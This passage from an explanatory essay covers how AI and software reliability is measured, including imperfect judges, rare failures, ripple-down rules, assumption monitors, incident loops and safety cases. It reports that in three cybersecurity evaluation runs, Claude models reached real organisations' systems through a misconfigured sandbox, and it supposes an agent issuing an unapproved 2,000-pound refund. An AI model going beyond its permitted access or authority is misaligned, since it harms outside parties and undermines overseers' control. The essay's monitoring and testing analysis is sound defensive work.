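If the measured accuracy is 98 per cent, q1 is 1 and q0 is 0.5, the true accuracy is 0.48 / 0.5, or 96 per cent, so the failure rate is 4 per cent instead of the measured 2. Developers have to estimate q0 and q1 from cases where they already know the right verdict, which adds uncertainty.

Some judges are much worse than this. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic quality gate reported no failures in 100 test conversations. If the gate were reliable, this would put the failure rate below about 3 per cent, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A language model also graded the conversations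 and often described the defects in its notes, but nobody had connected its grades to the gate. If a judge never detects the relevant failures, a count of zero puts no upper limit on how often they occur.

*The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment* (Ammann, Brilliant and Knight, 1992) found that more testing does not necessarily solve this problem. Testers can still reach very low limits on the failure rate, but they cannot raise their confidence in those limits as high as they like without strong assumptions about how well they detect errors. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that all the experts on a panel share a mistaken belief about a drug. If they do, they would mark the resulting bad advice as correct every time, so a million cases marked correct would do nothing to remove that doubt.

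The cases that Knauf and colleagues planned to use do not meet the other condition, random sampling, because their generator derives them from the system's own rules. The wine program could pass every such case and still fail 30 per cent of the diners at a restaurant known for its boiled Asian fowl.

A developer needs cases chosen for coverage to find errors, and a random sample to estimate how often the system fails. If people order a certain dish once in 10,000 dinners, a random sample of 345 has only about a 3 per cent chance of including it, while a generator that works through the rules will include it if some rule mentions it. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that even a random sample describes only the place it came from, because the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another.

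Developers can also estimate the chance of a failure unlike any they have seen. The classic method, devised by statisticians for problems such as estimating unseen animal species, counts the kinds seen exactly once. If 1,000 sessions with a coding agent include five kinds of failure that each occurred once, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is about 5/1,000, or 0.5 per cent. A developer who recalculates this after every session and stops when it looks low may be stopping when the estimate is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper limit that remains valid whenever the developer stops. It also adapts the limit to tests drawn from a different mix of tasks and to cheap, imperfect judges. The method doesn't require a list of possible failures in advance, but someone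 must still recognise each failure when it happens.

### Failures too rare to test for

Tightening the limit to 0.1 per cent raises the number of random cases a system has to pass to about 3,000. At the pace Knauf and colleagues assumed for their panel, each expert would spend 450 hours on them.

For some equipment in airliners, the requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. That sounds excessive, but Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. They then consider an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t0 hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another t hours is:

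t0 / (t0 + t)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. To establish a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure, an observer must first watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years.

Other evidence gives only limited assurance. If a company has used the same method on ten projects and all ten met their reliability targets, a similar calculation gives the next project an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its target. The remaining 1 in 12 chance of missing it is far too high for an airliner.

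Some later writers read the 1993 paper as setting a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and say that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers can collect. Much faster computers had let developers simulate far more hours of operation, but developers then had to worry more about whether the simulation was realistic and whether it evaluated the results correctly.

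### Correcting one case at a time

Testing can reveal a gap or limit its size, but someone has to change something to make it smaller. Ripple-down rules, the method that Compton and his colleagues developed for expert systems, let an expert correct each error in the context of the case where it occurred. With the wine program, it would work roughly like this:

1. The program recommends a fruity red for boiled Asian fowl, and a sommelier says it should be a white.
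2. The program shows her the case that originally led to the rule, say grilled Western fowl, and asks how the two dinners differ.
3. She picks "boiled".
4. The program adds an exception, "white if boiled", which it considers only after the fowl rule has applied.
5. It checks that the earlier case still gets the red.

The sommelier only has to compare two dinners, which is much easier than stating a general rule about wine. Her exception can't affect the advice about pork, because the program never reaches it when the dinner is pork. But the exception may still be too broad. If boiled Western fowl goes with red, the program will get that dinner wrong until somebody notices and adds an exception to the exception. She may also have to repeat herself, because veal has its own rule and would need its own exception for boiling.

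The 2004 workshop volume edited by Kang and colleagues includes papers that apply the method to a call centre, web documents and simulated football. The best evidence for steady correction is still the falling error rate of the medical system that Compton maintained, though it doesn't show how much of the improvement, if any, depended on the structure of ripple-down rules.

That system's figures suggest how much longer each error takes to find as errors become rarer. Suppose an expert reviews every case and spends a minute on each. At the early rate of 40 errors per thousand cases, she finds one every 25 minutes. At the final rate of 3 per thousand, finding one takes her more than five and a half hours. She also finds only the errors she can recognise, so this method mainly narrows the second gap, between expert knowledge and the specification. To narrow the first, she would need to learn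 how the cases turned out.

### Watching the assumptions

An environment assumption may fail some time before the failure does any harm. Krentsel and colleagues therefore recommend a monitor for every important assumption that a machine can observe, with a response agreed in advance, such as stopping a release, switching to a simpler system or calling a person. If the zoo with the turnstile bought a camera that counts people, the camera could compare its total with the number of pushes and alert the staff when a child crawls under the barrier.

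A simple monitor might have caught a recent failure in AI testing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations. According to Krentsel and colleagues, the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but in three runs a wrongly configured environment let them reach the systems of three real organisations, which they treated as part of the exercise. A random sample of 345 runs would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of including any of the three. A monitor that stopped a run at any outside connection would probably have caught them all, if someone had thought to check the assumption of isolation. This judgement relies on hindsight, and Krentsel and colleagues report no measurements of how much monitors reduce failures.

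A monitor is useful only if someone can act on its warning in time. At Warsaw, a warning during the landing would have been of little use because the crew could not override the braking logic. Records from earlier flights might have helped more. If they had shown that landings in strong winds regularly left several seconds between the two wheels touching down, engineers could have seen that the assumption was weak before it caused an accident.

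False alarms add to the burden of monitoring. A check that raises a false alarm on one request in a thousand will raise 1,000 a day in a service that handles a million requests daily, and people soon learn to ignore it. Monitors also cover only the assumptions that someone wrote down. Krentsel and colleagues suggest having agents write the monitors, but warn that a monitor derived from the same documents as the program may have the same omissions. They want people to review the monitors and add measurements from independent sources.

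### Revising the specification after release

When people reject something that a system has done in use, developers can treat the incident as evidence about the specification. Krentsel and colleagues propose a loop in which a team preserves the evidence, works out the cause, revises whatever was at fault, repeats the tests and releases the new version gradually. Suppose an agent refunds 2,000 pounds without asking anyone, and the company is unhappy about this. The right repair depends on the cause:

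- If a written rule required approval above 1,000 pounds, the program broke it. The team should correct the program and add a test.
- If there was no such rule, the specification was incomplete, and the team should add one.
- If the rule existed but the payment service sent amounts in pounds when the developers had assumed pence, the agent read 2,000 pounds as 20. The team should correct the model of the environment.

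In the second case, fixing only the program might still allow the next version to do the same thing. Krentsel and colleagues also want the agent to ask a person about any case unlike the ones people have judged before, such as its first refund of more than 1,000 pounds.

Gradual release limits the harm while the team learns. If a fault affects one request in 10,000 and the service handles a million requests a day, a full release would cause about 100 failures a day. If the new version handles only 1 per cent of requests, it would cause about one a day, with a 63 per cent chance of at least one on the first day. However, the release is slower, and rarer faults will take longer to appear.

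Krentsel and colleagues have not measured the effect of their loop. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for an ordinary cycle of finding and fixing faults, taken from the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time increased almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. They explain that the faults behind frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. These figures are for program faults, but omissions in a specification would probably follow the same pattern, since people notice the common ones first.

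A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be confident in a critical system after a repair except to run it for a long time again. Lessons from past incidents also need maintenance. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of doubling a time limit because another service is slow. The longer limit should last only until that service is fixed, and a program that needs fast responses should never copy it. They recall that the knowledge bases of expert systems became inconsistent and expensive to maintain, and they expect agents to propose lessons faster than people can check them.

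The loop relies on learning from failures, so it is a poor fit for systems whose first serious failure would be a disaster. It also depends on people noticing that something is wrong. If a program recommends a drug whose side effects take ten years to appear, doctors and patients will have no reason to object until then.

### Recording what remains unproved

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide it into claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. They also distinguish kinds of reasoning, so that a reader can tell a deduction from a statistical estimate or a comparison with another system. Krentsel and colleagues recommend that such an argument also list its assumptions, the uses it covers and the events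 that would invalidate it. A short version for a tax program that uses a language model to read payslips might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The program calculates the right tax for employees with one job |
| Evidence | A proof that the arithmetic is correct, and 3,000 randomly chosen returns with no errors found |
| Argument | The proof covers every taxable income; the sample puts the rate of errors from any source below about 0.1 per cent |
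| Assumptions | The checkers recognised every error; next year's users will resemble this year's |
| Uses covered | Returns for 2026, with no income from self-employment |
| What would invalidate it | A new tax law, a court ruling or a change to the language model |

The last three rows list most of what remains unproved, where a regulator can challenge it. The table will not include assumptions that nobody has noticed.

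Lee and colleagues give several reasons why this is harder for AI systems than for conventional ones. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so they can't list all the hazards from its design. Many tasks have no agreed right answer, and the argument may have to be that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. Those may have been unreliable too, and often nobody certified them. The supplier may also change the model without telling the system's owner.

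For these reasons, Lee and colleagues want developers to update the safety case throughout the system's life, using results from tests and monitoring, and to keep every approved version in a registry. If the supplier replaces the model that reads the payslips, the proof about the arithmetic still holds, but the test on 3,000 returns no longer supports the claim, so someone has to repeat it.
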